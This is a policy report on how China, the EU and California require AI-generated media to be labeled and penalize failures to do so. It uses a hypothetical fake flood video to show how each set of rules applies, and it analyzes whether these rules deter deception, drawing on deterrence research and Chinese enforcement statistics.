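# How Labeling Rules for Synthetic Media Have Been Enforced in China, the EU and the United States

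## What the rules in China, the EU and the United States require

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. Several governments now require companies, and sometimes ordinary users, to label this material so that people can tell it from real recordings. China's main requirements began to apply in January 2023, and more technical ones followed in September 2025. Requirements in the EU and California began to apply on 2 August 2026. The United States has no such federal law.

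The rules differ mostly in whom they bind. Several companies and people are involved in making and sharing a synthetic video, and lawmakers in each place have put duties on only some of them.

### Labels, metadata, watermarks and deepfakes

An explicit label is a mark that a viewer or listener can perceive, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. An implicit label is machine-readable: software can find it, and people do not see it. It usually sits in the file's metadata, the block of descriptive data that travels with a file and holds such things as its date and source. Provenance metadata is metadata that records which tool made the file. Its main signed format is Content Credentials, which follows a technical standard called C2PA. ("Signed" means that a cryptographic signature lets software check whether anyone has changed the record since.)

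Metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so someone who films a picture on a phone screen copies the picture without its metadata. Engineers developed watermarks partly for this reason. A watermark is a signal embedded in the pixels or the sound itself, and it is meant to survive when the metadata is lost. A logo printed on the picture is called a "visible watermark" and works as an explicit label.

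A provider is a company that offers an AI system. A platform is a service that distributes users' posts, such as Douyin, TikTok or YouTube. EU law adds a third role, the deployer, which is a person or body that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as synthetic image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Chinese rules and California's act do not rely on the term and cover synthetic content in general, though China requires an explicit label only where the output might mislead the public.

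Suppose someone uses a video app to generate a fifteen-second clip of brown water pouring down the main street of a real town. The town has not flooded, but the clip looks like phone footage. The person posts it on a short-video platform with a caption about a burst dam, and other people download it and repost it elsewhere.

### The flood clip in China

Two sets of rules govern the clip in China. The Deep Synthesis Provisions have been in force since 10 January 2023. ("Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for generating or editing media with AI.) An online archive of AI laws has an English translation, AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The Labeling Measures have been in force since 1 September 2025, and the same archive includes them as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The Cyberspace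 Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, issued the Labeling Measures with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to the notice at the head of the CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and sets the format of the marks, including the size of the lettering.

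Some duties apply before the clip exists. The provider of the video app must verify who its users are, by phone number, identity card or another official route, and may not offer publishing services to unverified users. A service with the capacity to sway public opinion or mobilize people must also file with the regulators, and since September 2025 a provider that files an algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment has had to include material on its labeling. App stores have a part as well. A store must ask each developer whether the app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's labeling material. The Deep Synthesis Provisions had already obliged stores to check filings, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. (How strictly anyone applies filing and identity checks is a separate matter from the text.)

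When a person types a prompt and an app generates the flood video, the provider must add two marks. One is an explicit label, required for services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". Article 17 of China's Deep Synthesis Provisions lists these services, including chatbots, voice cloning and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. An annex to the national standard specifically lists text-to-video services, so the flood video needs a visible label.

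The Standardization Administration of China's standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), specifies the label for AI-generated video. The label's wording must combine a term for AI with a term for generation or synthesis. The label must appear at an edge or in a corner of the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds at normal playing speed. Its letters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. Further labels in the middle or at the end of the video are optional. If the app lets the user download the clip, the downloaded file must also contain the label.

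The implicit label is a short string in the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (for AI-generated content). The string has seven slots:

- a status code: 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects that it is;
- the provider's name or code, and the provider's serial number for this clip;
- the name or code of the platform that distributes the clip, and that platform's serial number for it (when the provider first writes the string, these repeat the provider's own details);
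- two spare fields, in which companies can store security data such as a digital signature over the metadata.

In principle, this makes the clip traceable to a person, because the string identifies the provider, and the provider keeps logs and has verified its user's identity. This works only if the metadata is still there. The Labeling Measures encourage providers to add a watermark too, and the standard permits one, but neither requires it.

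Under Article 9 of China's Labeling Measures, a provider may give a user a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one and the service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labeling it. The provider must keep the relevant logs, including information on who received the copy, for at least six months. The exception covers only explicit labels, so the metadata label must stay.

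When the person posts the clip, both poster and platform have something to do. The poster must declare that the content is synthetic and use the labeling function that the platform is obliged to offer. The platform must inspect the metadata and then put one of three notices next to the video. Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, sets out the grades:

- *Confirmed.* The metadata holds an implicit label, and the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
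- *Possible.* The metadata holds no implicit label, but the poster has declared the content synthetic. Viewers learn that it may be AI-generated.
- *Suspected.* The metadata and the poster are both silent, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation.

The strength of the notice depends on the evidence, which has a slightly odd result. A poster who honestly declares a clip synthetic gets only the weaker notice "possible" if the file has lost its metadata, even though nobody is better placed to know. In all three cases the platform then writes the status, its own name and its serial number into the metadata. If a clip has no implicit label and no declaration, and the platform notices no trace of synthesis, the clip runs without any notice and the platform has still complied with the wording of Article 6.

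When someone re-shares a clip with its metadata intact, the next platform repeats the check and replaces the previous platform's entries with its own, while the provider's entries stay. The metadata of a clip found on a fifth platform therefore identifies the app that made it and the fifth platform, but none of the four platforms before it. Article 10 of China's Labeling Measures prohibits maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, and supplying tools for doing so. This covers re-sharers who maliciously remove labels from a file, whereas EU and Californian law do not.

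Penalties are the least precise part of the Chinese rules. The Labeling Measures set no fines. Article 13 leaves the competent departments to handle violations under other laws, and Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions takes a similar approach. One of those other instruments, the 2021 provisions on algorithmic recommendation, is cited in the Measures as part of their legal basis. The 2021 provisions prohibit platforms from continuing to transmit synthetic content that they have found without a conspicuous label. Article 31 of those provisions sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) for a platform that refuses to correct the problem or commits a serious violation.

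The Cybersecurity Law allows much larger fines. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the fines for companies that neglect their cybersecurity duties, according to the Library of Congress (2026). China Daily reports a range of 500,000 to 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure whose failures have serious consequences. A separate change, which is the one relevant to the flood clip, sets stricter penalties for network operators that fail to stop prohibited information. A false report of a disaster may well count as prohibited information, but a missing label alone does not make a video prohibited. In April 2026, regulators punished three platforms specifically over labeling, using inquiries, orders to correct, warnings and penalties for the staff responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*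 (2026).

In China, the person who made the clip also faces a heavier penalty for spreading a false disaster report than for failing to declare that the clip is synthetic. Failing to declare it carries no fixed sanction. Under Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law, people who fabricate disaster reports and spread them online face up to three years in prison if they seriously disrupt public order, and three to seven years if the consequences are grave.

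### Why the Chinese standard relies on metadata

Chinese regulators chose visible labels plus metadata, knowing that this was not the most robust option. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, described how the system came about in a February 2026 article, which Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates in full. Yu grants that the industry regards watermarking as a robust form of implicit label, but says that it is complicated and that most Chinese websites and platforms are small or medium-sized and lack the engineers for it. The drafters consulted companies and ran pilots with the big platforms before settling on this combination of labels and metadata, which was moderately difficult to implement. Companies that want more protection can use the spare fields in the metadata.

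Cost also explains why the metadata records only the last platform. Yu acknowledges that recording every platform the content passes through would make tracing effective, but says it would add to everyone's transmission, storage and processing costs.

The third choice matters most for deception. The system does not require platforms to detect synthetic content because, according to Yu, their ability to recognize it is limited. Instead, users declare synthetic content and platforms pick up traces of it where they can, which the article calls a low-cost approach.

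This defense of the system comes from one of the officials who run it, so it is likely to be flattering, but the standard's design supports it. The standard's diagram of implicit labels shows the watermark in a dotted box, and the standard adds that it sets no requirement for it. The audio rules also keep the burden light. The explicit label on a sound clip can be a spoken notice or just a rhythm, short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu presents the rhythm as a concise solution for clips too short for a spoken warning, but listeners first have to learn what it means.

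If someone records the flood clip off a screen, crops out the label and uploads it without a declaration, the platform receives a file with no metadata. It then has to rely on its own detection, and the rules set no minimum for how good that has to be. Yu writes that work on watermarking, detection and mutual recognition of implicit labels between platforms will continue.

### The flood clip in the EU

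According to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Chinese law binds model developers, service providers, app stores, platforms and end users, and on paper the framework goes further than the EU's in several respects. For a synthetic clip, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act binds the provider and, if there is one, the deployer.

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. No visible label is required at this stage, so the person in the example can download a flood scene without one. The mark must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, a requirement that puts the EU on the other side of the trade-off that Yu describes. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client note, reports that the European Commission and the AI Board (the body of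 member-state representatives) concluded that no single technique currently meets all four requirements. The Code of Practice therefore generally asks for two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Six independent experts drafted the Code, which is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

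The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs it can cite it as evidence of compliance, although national authorities can still investigate what the provider actually does. A provider that does not sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and authorities will assess such cases individually, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026). Signatories must offer detection tools, generally free of charge, and make watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027.

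Under guidelines that the European Commission finalized on 20 July 2026, spellchecking, minor polishing and machine translation count as standard editing, which does not have to be marked. Providers may also leave out the mark for closed business-to-business uses with safeguards against misuse. Neither exception covers consumer video apps.

The duties in Article 50 started on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give generative systems already on the market before that date a grace period to begin marking, which ended on 2 December. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the EU published the amendment on 24 July and that it entered into force three days later. If the flood app launched in the spring, a clip from October could lawfully leave it unmarked. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points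 out that the deferral covers only the marking duty in Article 50(2), and that deployers had to label deepfakes from August regardless. Images, audio and video generated before 2 August do not have to be marked retroactively.

The visible label is required when the clip is uploaded. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, a deployer who uses AI to produce a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The flood clip fits the definition because it shows a real town and passes for real footage. If it showed an invented valley, one could argue about whether it resembles anything that exists. Context also matters under the Commission's guidelines, and content that its audience does not expect to be authentic may fall outside the definition. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a lighter form of disclosure. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, posting a clip on the open internet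 may be enough to trigger the duty, even if nobody aimed it at Europe. The Code describes a clear visual label that appears when the viewer first sees the content, and the Commission has designed a standard icon that qualifies.

The duty to label depends on who posts the fake, though. The AI Act exempts individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, and its definition of deployer also excludes them. A news site, a campaign or an advertising agency that posts the fake flood must label it, but a teenager who posts it for laughs or a neighbor who posts it out of malice does not have to. A creator who earns money from the account is probably a deployer. Hoaxes often come from private accounts, so this is a large gap, and the provider's machine-readable mark is the only thing in the AI Act that covers it.

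People who only re-share a file fall outside Article 50 of the EU AI Act because they have not used an AI system. The Article also does not forbid them from removing the marks.

A platform has no duty under Article 50 to mark the flood clip merely because it distributes it. The relevant rule is in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, and it applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 35(1) requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the systemic risks they have identified, such as risks to public security or elections. It lists measures they may choose from, including, in point (k), marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to flag such content. A platform can therefore leave the flood clip unlabeled without breaking the Digital Services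 Act if it deals with the risk adequately in some other way. If it does not deal with the risk, it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Providers and deployers that breach Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The amending regulation also bans AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

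### The flood clip in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires anyone to label a synthetic clip. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, found no comprehensive federal AI statute as of 15 August 2026 and described state law as the source of many binding rules for specific uses. Morgan Lewis, in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), described federal efforts on synthetic content as still at an early stage that month. Labeling requirements therefore depend on the state, and California's AI Transparency Act is the most developed.

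That act has changed since the summer of 2026, so descriptions from then are out of date. The legislature passed it in 2024 with a start date of 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. At first, the act applied only to providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and it required them to offer users the option of a visible label. Governor Gavin Newsom then signed SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September 2026. The bill's text at CalMatters (2026) removes both the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label. It also bars pending lawsuits from continuing if the conduct at issue is no longer a violation.

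So the provider of the flood app now has one marking duty in California, and it concerns an implicit label (the statute's phrase is "latent disclosure"). The label has to convey:

- the name of the provider, and the name and version of the system;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content.

As far as technically feasible, it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and compatible with recognized industry standards. The duty does not cover text or minor changes such as cropping and resizing. The legislature found that "conflicting manifest and latent provenance information" damages trust in both the content and the people it depicts, which is a reason to distrust visible labels.

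The act requires each provider to offer a free public tool that lets anyone upload a file and learn whether that provider's system made it. A viewer who doubts a flood video does not know which of many apps it came from, and a negative result from one tool rules out only that app. The act allows providers to send users to a shared third-party tool instead.

The act places no duty on people who post content, and none on platforms until 1 January 2027. From then on, social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search platforms with more than two million unique monthly users must detect provenance data attached to the content they distribute and show users whether it identifies the content as AI-generated or as a camera recording. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) carries the current wording, which Newsom also signed on 30 September. As far as is technically feasible, platforms may not knowingly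 strip this data when content is uploaded, distributed or downloaded. If a platform lets users download the provenance data, the format must make it hard to attach the data to an unrelated file, since a real camera's credentials on a fake image of a flood would be worse than no credentials. These rules apply only to data that follows widely adopted standards. If the metadata is missing, a Californian platform has nothing to display, and the act has no equivalent of China's "possible" and "suspected" notices.

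From 1 January 2027, sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that does not add the required marks, which matters if the person faked the flood on a home computer. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must embed provenance data by default in what the devices capture, so a recording of a real flood made on one of them would carry evidence of its origin.

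The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day that a provider, platform or device maker is out of compliance counts as a separate violation, so the penalty comes to about $150,000 for a month and $1.8 million for a year. The law does not make clear whether each unmarked file is also a violation, which would raise these totals. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue.

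It is uncertain whether the courts will uphold all of these rules. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes challenges to California's measures on AI-generated content based on free speech, platform liability and the limits of state power, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. California has meanwhile continued to add narrower requirements. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) lists a disclosure requirement for advertisements that prominently feature a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated figure that looks human but does not depict a particular real person.

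Elsewhere in the United States, the most common labeling rules cover elections. By the end of 2025, more than two dozen states had passed laws on deepfakes in political communication. Some ban deceptive content outright in the weeks before a vote, while others allow it with a disclaimer. Washington's 2023 law requires a disclaimer and lets candidates sue for damages if their likeness appears in undisclosed synthetic media. Florida's law, in force since July 2024, requires a prescribed disclaimer on political ads that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the ad is intended to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot measure. A sponsor who omits the disclaimer commits a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail.

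Neither law covers the fake flood on its own. It would have to appear in a political advertisement, for example one that also shows the governor.

### The duties side by side

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. For penalties, it lists the maximum set in each rule's text, except for China, where it lists the general laws regulators use to punish labeling violations.

| Duty | Who holds it | Maximum penalty | Start |
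|---|---|---|---|
| **China:** verify users' identity; file the service where it can sway opinion | Provider | No scale of its own; general laws | 10 January 2023 |
| **China:** put an explicit label on output that may mislead | Provider | No scale of its own; general laws | 10 January 2023; standard format from 1 September 2025 |
| **China:** put an implicit label in the metadata | Provider | No scale of its own; general laws | 1 September 2025 in its present form |
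| **China:** check metadata, show one of three notices, update the metadata | Platform | General laws; 100,000 yuan under the 2021 algorithm rules for knowingly transmitting unlabeled content | 1 September 2025 |
| **China:** check developers' labeling material | App store | No scale of its own; general laws | 1 September 2025 |
| **China:** declare synthetic content; do not tamper with labels | User (tampering: anyone) | No scale of its own; up to seven years in prison for false disaster reports | 1 September 2025 |
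| **EU:** mark output in machine-readable form, Article 50(2) | Provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| **EU:** disclose deepfakes, Article 50(4) | Deployer; private users exempt | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026 |
| **EU:** reduce systemic risks, with labels as one option, Digital Services Act Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms and search engines | 6% of worldwide turnover | August 2023 for the first platforms |
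| **US federal:** no general labeling duty | – | – | – |
| **California:** put an implicit label in images, audio and video; offer a free verification tool | Provider | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | 2 August 2026; all sizes of provider from 30 September 2026 |
| **California:** detect and show provenance data; do not strip it | Platform with over 2 million monthly users | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | 1 January 2027 |
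| **California:** do not knowingly offer models that leave out the marks | Model-hosting site | $5,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| **California:** embed provenance data in recordings by default | Maker of cameras, phones and recorders | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | 1 January 2028 |
| **Florida:** put a disclaimer on deceptive AI content in political advertisements | Sponsor of the advertisement | Up to a year in jail, plus civil penalties | 1 July 2024 |

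## How a labeling rule could deter deception

Labeling rules carry penalties, and economists have a standard account of how penalties work, which Gary Becker set out for crime in 1968. A person obeys a rule when the chance of getting caught, times the penalty, exceeds the gain from breaking it. For someone posting a synthetic clip, the condition is

*q* × *P* > *g*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *P* is the penalty and *g* is what the poster gains by leaving off the label. The rule starts to deter when *q* passes *g*/*P*.

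In a hypothetical case, a fake clip earns its poster 500 yuan without a label and 300 yuan with one, so leaving off the label earns an extra 200 yuan. If the platform catches the poster, it bans the account, which costs the poster 5,000 yuan in future income. The rule deters the poster once the chance of getting caught passes 200/5,000, or 4 percent. But if the poster can replace the account for 1,000 yuan, the ban costs only 1,000 yuan, and the threshold rises to 20 percent.

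Authorities usually try to raise *q* or *P*, but they could also shrink *g* by letting labeled clips earn as much as unlabeled ones. Some platforms say they already do this. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube states that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's reach or its eligibility to earn money. Viewers may still click on labeled clips less often, which platform policy can't fix.

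The penalty for not disclosing can also be zero. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found four platforms, including LinkedIn and X, that detect and label AI content but do not require users to disclose it. If the only consequence of being caught is a label, a poster who does not disclose earns 500 yuan when the platform misses the clip and 300 when it detects it, while a poster who discloses always earns 300. Whatever the detection rate, disclosing never earns more than staying silent, so the rule does not deter silence.

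Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build a fuller model, in which a creator can avoid AI, use it openly or use it and keep quiet. Let *v* be the value of an AI-made clip when nobody knows its origin, *f* the fraction of that value that survives an AI label, and *k* the further fraction that survives when the platform exposes a creator who kept quiet. Rearranged, their payoffs make disclosure the better choice when

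*q* × [*P* + *fv*(1 − *k*)] > (1 − *q*) × *v*(1 − *f*)

The left side is the expected loss from exposure, including lost trust, and the right side is the expected gain from escaping it. A creator who gets caught also loses the extra earnings, unlike in the simple condition, because the platform adds the label. That lowers the thresholds in the example slightly, to 3.8 and 16.7 percent if exposure causes no loss of trust.

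Lost trust alone is a weak deterrent. With no penalty and the values Wu and colleagues use for their diagrams (60 percent detection accuracy and *k* = 0.8), a creator discloses only if a labeled clip keeps at least 77 percent of its value. The clip in the example keeps 60 percent, so its poster would not disclose.

The model's results for platforms are more troubling. The penalty that maximizes the platform's profit is high while AI content is poor, but it falls to zero once AI content is so good that creators stop making anything else. Where some creators conceal their AI use, better detection lowers the platform's profit because it puts unpopular labels on content people would otherwise enjoy. The model leaves out fines on the platform, and it deals with whether content is AI-made, not whether it is false. Still, it gives lawmakers a reason to put duties on platforms, which may choose weak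 enforcement if they follow their own interest.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists find that people respond differently to a 4 percent chance of losing 5,000 yuan than to a 40 percent chance of losing 500, although the two would deter equally if only the expected loss mattered.

The criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. When Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders to federal courts with far longer sentences, researchers found no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and faced adult courts. But in a randomized trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that a penalty need only be severe enough to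 hurt. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, call the evidence for deterrence mixed overall, but they also find that crime responds far more clearly to policing and attractive legal work than to harsher sentences.

Certainty of punishment, *q*, is also hard to achieve because, as Nagin points out, it combines several probabilities. Someone has to notice an unlabeled clip, establish that it is synthetic, connect it to a person and then act. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time (another invented figure), the chance of punishment would be about 6 percent.

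Deterrence depends on the risk that people perceive. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, and adds that the effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below roughly 30 percent has little or no effect. If that estimate applies to people posting videos, both thresholds in the worked example are too low.

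The estimate comes from research on crime and may not apply to labeling rules, because frequent posters get far more practice at judging the risk than burglars do. Someone who posts fifty clips at a 4 percent risk each has an 87 percent chance of getting caught at least once, so prolific posters should quickly learn the real risk, even if it is low. Tyler describes a publicized crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offenses until drivers realized how small the risk still was, and then offending returned to its earlier level. A short campaign against unlabeled content could also have only a temporary effect.

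Many labeling duties fall on companies, and the evidence of deterrence is even weaker for them. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found that regulatory policy, such as inspections, was the only single strategy that deterred companies significantly, though not consistently. Combinations of strategies deterred them consistently. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an evidence rating from the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, found that laws, regulatory policies and punitive sanctions had no significant effect on companies, and rates these deterrents as ineffective. That rating rests on cross-sectional studies, which compare companies at one point in time and so have trouble separating cause from effect.

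Labeling violations by providers may be easier to deter than most corporate crime. A regulator can generate a clip with a company's app and check the file for marks in minutes, so a provider that omits them runs a high risk of being caught if anyone checks. Checking a platform is harder because the regulator must first know which of its clips are synthetic.

### Three kinds of poster

A careless poster did not know about the rule or forgot to tick the box, and would have labeled the clip if prompted. Such a poster gains nothing by leaving the clip unlabeled, so *g* is zero and any penalty is enough in theory, but a penalty may do nothing in practice because the careless poster never weighs the risk.

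The deterrence condition best describes a poster who wants views and the money they bring, and who will label synthetic media when leaving it unlabeled is no longer profitable.

An honest label would defeat a determined deceiver's purpose, so leaving it off preserves the entire value of the deception. A fraudster who expects to take 20,000 yuan from victims with a fake video will not be deterred by a 5,000-yuan penalty for failing to label it, even if capture is certain, though the much heavier penalties for fraud may matter. Other deceivers do not want money. According to Tyler, deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary but fails for expressive ones, and weighing risks and benefits does not usually drive or prevent terrorism. Propagandists and people with a grudge are probably closer to expressive offenders than to burglars.

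Marking by the provider should work best on careless posters, because it does not depend on their remembering anything. The closest evidence comes from taxes. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, a random half of whom the tax authority audited. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported, and substantial on income that people reported themselves. The working-paper version puts the rates at 0.3 percent and 37 percent. A provider's mark resembles the employer's report, while a label the creator must declare resembles self-reported income.

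The comparison fails in one respect, because posters can strip the metadata from a clip, while taxpayers cannot delete an employer's report from the tax office's files. A profit-seeking poster will strip it if doing so costs less than the 200 yuan gained by not disclosing that the clip is synthetic. A determined deceiver will also strip the mark, or use a tool that never adds one. Provider marking is therefore likely to produce a large rise in labeled content, most of it harmless, and little change in serious deception.

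Platform labeling should affect profit-seeking posters most. Better detection raises *q*, and the label removes the extra earnings immediately, without a hearing or a fine. Careless posters would probably respond to a prompt at upload. Labeling hinders a determined deceiver only if the label appears before people see the post, and a fake flood video may cause panic within a few hours. Labeling only some fakes could even help the deceiver if it makes the unlabeled ones seem more believable.

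Much of this is prevention, which does not depend on fear of punishment. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, discuss "capable guardianship", in which companies, officials or bystanders reduce the opportunities to offend. A platform that labels a clip at upload is a guardian in this sense, and it can stop a deception even when no penalty would have deterred the person responsible.

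Identity checks make it harder to replace an account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models strangers who meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. If identities are fixed, everyone can cooperate, because other players punish a cheater in the next round. If players can change identities freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer with a clean record. The paper proves that in this case, if players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious, no arrangement sustains substantially more cooperation than one in which everyone treats newcomers badly until they earn trust.

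They consider two remedies. One is an entry fee, which makes a new identity expensive but keeps out people who cannot pay. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which limits each person to one identity in a given community and need not reveal the person's name to anyone there. A real-name rule can do a similar job if the platform bans the person as well as the account. In the example, that would return the cost of a ban to 5,000 yuan and the threshold to 4 percent.

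Profit-seeking posters should therefore respond most to identity checks. The checks give careless posters no reason to change. Among determined deceivers, they should discourage local amateurs, whom the police could now find, more than organized groups that buy other people's accounts or work from abroad. Identity checks also don't reveal that a clip is synthetic, so they help only after somebody has noticed that it is.

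### Activity, coverage and deception

Reports on labeling rules tend to mix up three measures. Enforcement activity is what authorities and platforms do, such as removing posts, punishing accounts and imposing fines. Coverage is the share of content requiring a label that has one. Deception is how much false belief synthetic media cause.

Enforcement activity is the easiest measure to count but the hardest to interpret. A rise in punished accounts can mean more violations, more enforcement effort or better detection. Nagin makes a similar point about policing, where arrests per reported crime cannot measure the risk of being caught that kept other people from offending. Research on companies has the same weakness. Simpson and van Rooij discuss a review of long-term studies, most of which defined "offending" as an enforcement action and so left out violations that nobody caught.

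Coverage can also mislead, because it mostly reflects harmless clips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform carries 1,000 synthetic clips that need labels, 100 of them made to deceive. Before the rule, 200 of the harmless clips have labels. Afterwards 800 do, and the 100 deceptive clips are still unlabeled. Coverage has risen from 20 to 80 percent, but deception has not changed. If the 100 deceptive clips then disappeared, coverage would rise only to 89 percent (800 of 900).

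A study of advertising shows that disclosure can increase without deception falling. German authorities tightened the rules on disclosing paid posts in late 2016, while Spain had no comparable rules. Ershov and Mitchell (2021), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared about 600 German Instagram influencers with about 600 similar Spanish ones. They used software to identify paid posts by their wording, whether or not the influencer had disclosed them. Disclosure rose substantially in Germany, but so did undisclosed advertising. In the published version, Ershov and Mitchell (2025) estimated that all sponsored content increased by 12 percent.

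One explanation is that once some advertisements carry labels, followers take unlabeled posts to be sincere, which makes hidden advertising more valuable. Likes for undisclosed advertisements did rise relative to ordinary posts. The software could misclassify posts, and an influencer's hidden advertisement is a milder deception than a fake disaster. Still, counting only the disclosures would have made the rule look successful.

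### What data would show deterrence

To show that a labeling rule deters deception, researchers would first need to measure the number of deceptive synthetic posts or, better, the number of people who saw and believed them. They would need to draw random samples of posts before and after the rule and judge them by the same method, because an improved detector could find more fakes even if there were fewer.

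They also need to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Generating a convincing video keeps getting cheaper, so deception may grow even under a rule that works. Say deceptive clips rise from 100 to 150 in a country with a labeling rule and from 100 to 200 in a similar country without one. The rule may have prevented 50 clips, although a before-and-after comparison of the first country alone would make it look like a failure. Ershov and Mitchell used this method of comparing two countries, which depends on deception having followed the same trend in both before the rule. Researchers can partly check this from earlier years.

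Random assignment avoids that assumption. In the Danish study, the tax authority also sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters led people to report more income, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. A platform could likewise randomly assign creators to two groups, telling one that it will check one in ten of their posts and the other that it will check half. Checking posts at random would also give an unbiased estimate of coverage.

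If deceptive clips become less common on one platform, the deceivers may just have moved elsewhere. According to the evaluations that Nagin reviews, concentrating police on high-crime streets does not push a material amount of crime around the corner. But moving to another app is much easier than moving to another neighborhood, and a deceiver can also stop using AI and post old footage with a false caption, which no labeling rule covers.

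## China's published enforcement totals

Several times a year, the CAC announces how many posts platforms have removed and how many accounts they have penalized. These totals are the longest public record of enforcement activity in any country with labeling rules. They are hard to use as evidence about labeling because most also count offenses such as impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors.

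The table lists the totals by date of announcement. "Items" are posts, videos and other pieces of content, and the last column shows items divided by accounts. Nearly all the figures are rounded, usually down.

| Announced | Period | Items removed | Accounts penalized | Offenses counted | Items per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2023 | 10 March to 22 May 2023 | 1.4 million | 67,000 | Misinformation, illegal profiteering, impersonation of officials; not specific to AI | 21 |
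| 20 June 2025 | From April 2025 (AI campaign, phase one) | 960,000, plus 3,500 AI products | 3,700 | Harmful face-swapping and voice cloning, missing AI labels | 259 |
| 12 February 2026 | Not stated | 543,000 | 13,421 | Unlabeled AI content, including invented incidents and impersonation | 40 |
| By 7 March 2026 | Lunar New Year campaign | 708,000 | Nearly 40,000 | AI junk, rumors, impersonation, stirring up hostility | 18 |
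| 3 May 2026 | "Recently" | Not stated | 98,000 | Uncited sources, missing AI labels, missing fiction labels | – |
| 12 May 2026 | Since January 2026 | 520,000 videos | 68,000 | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos | 8 |
| 6 July 2026 | From late April (AI campaign, phase one) | 6 million, plus 14,000 AI products | 26,000 | Unregistered models, weak safety filters, data poisoning, missing AI labels | 231 |
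| 10 July 2026 | About two months from May | 241,000 videos | 21,000 | Breaches of short-video labeling rules; every named case is staged fiction | 11 |
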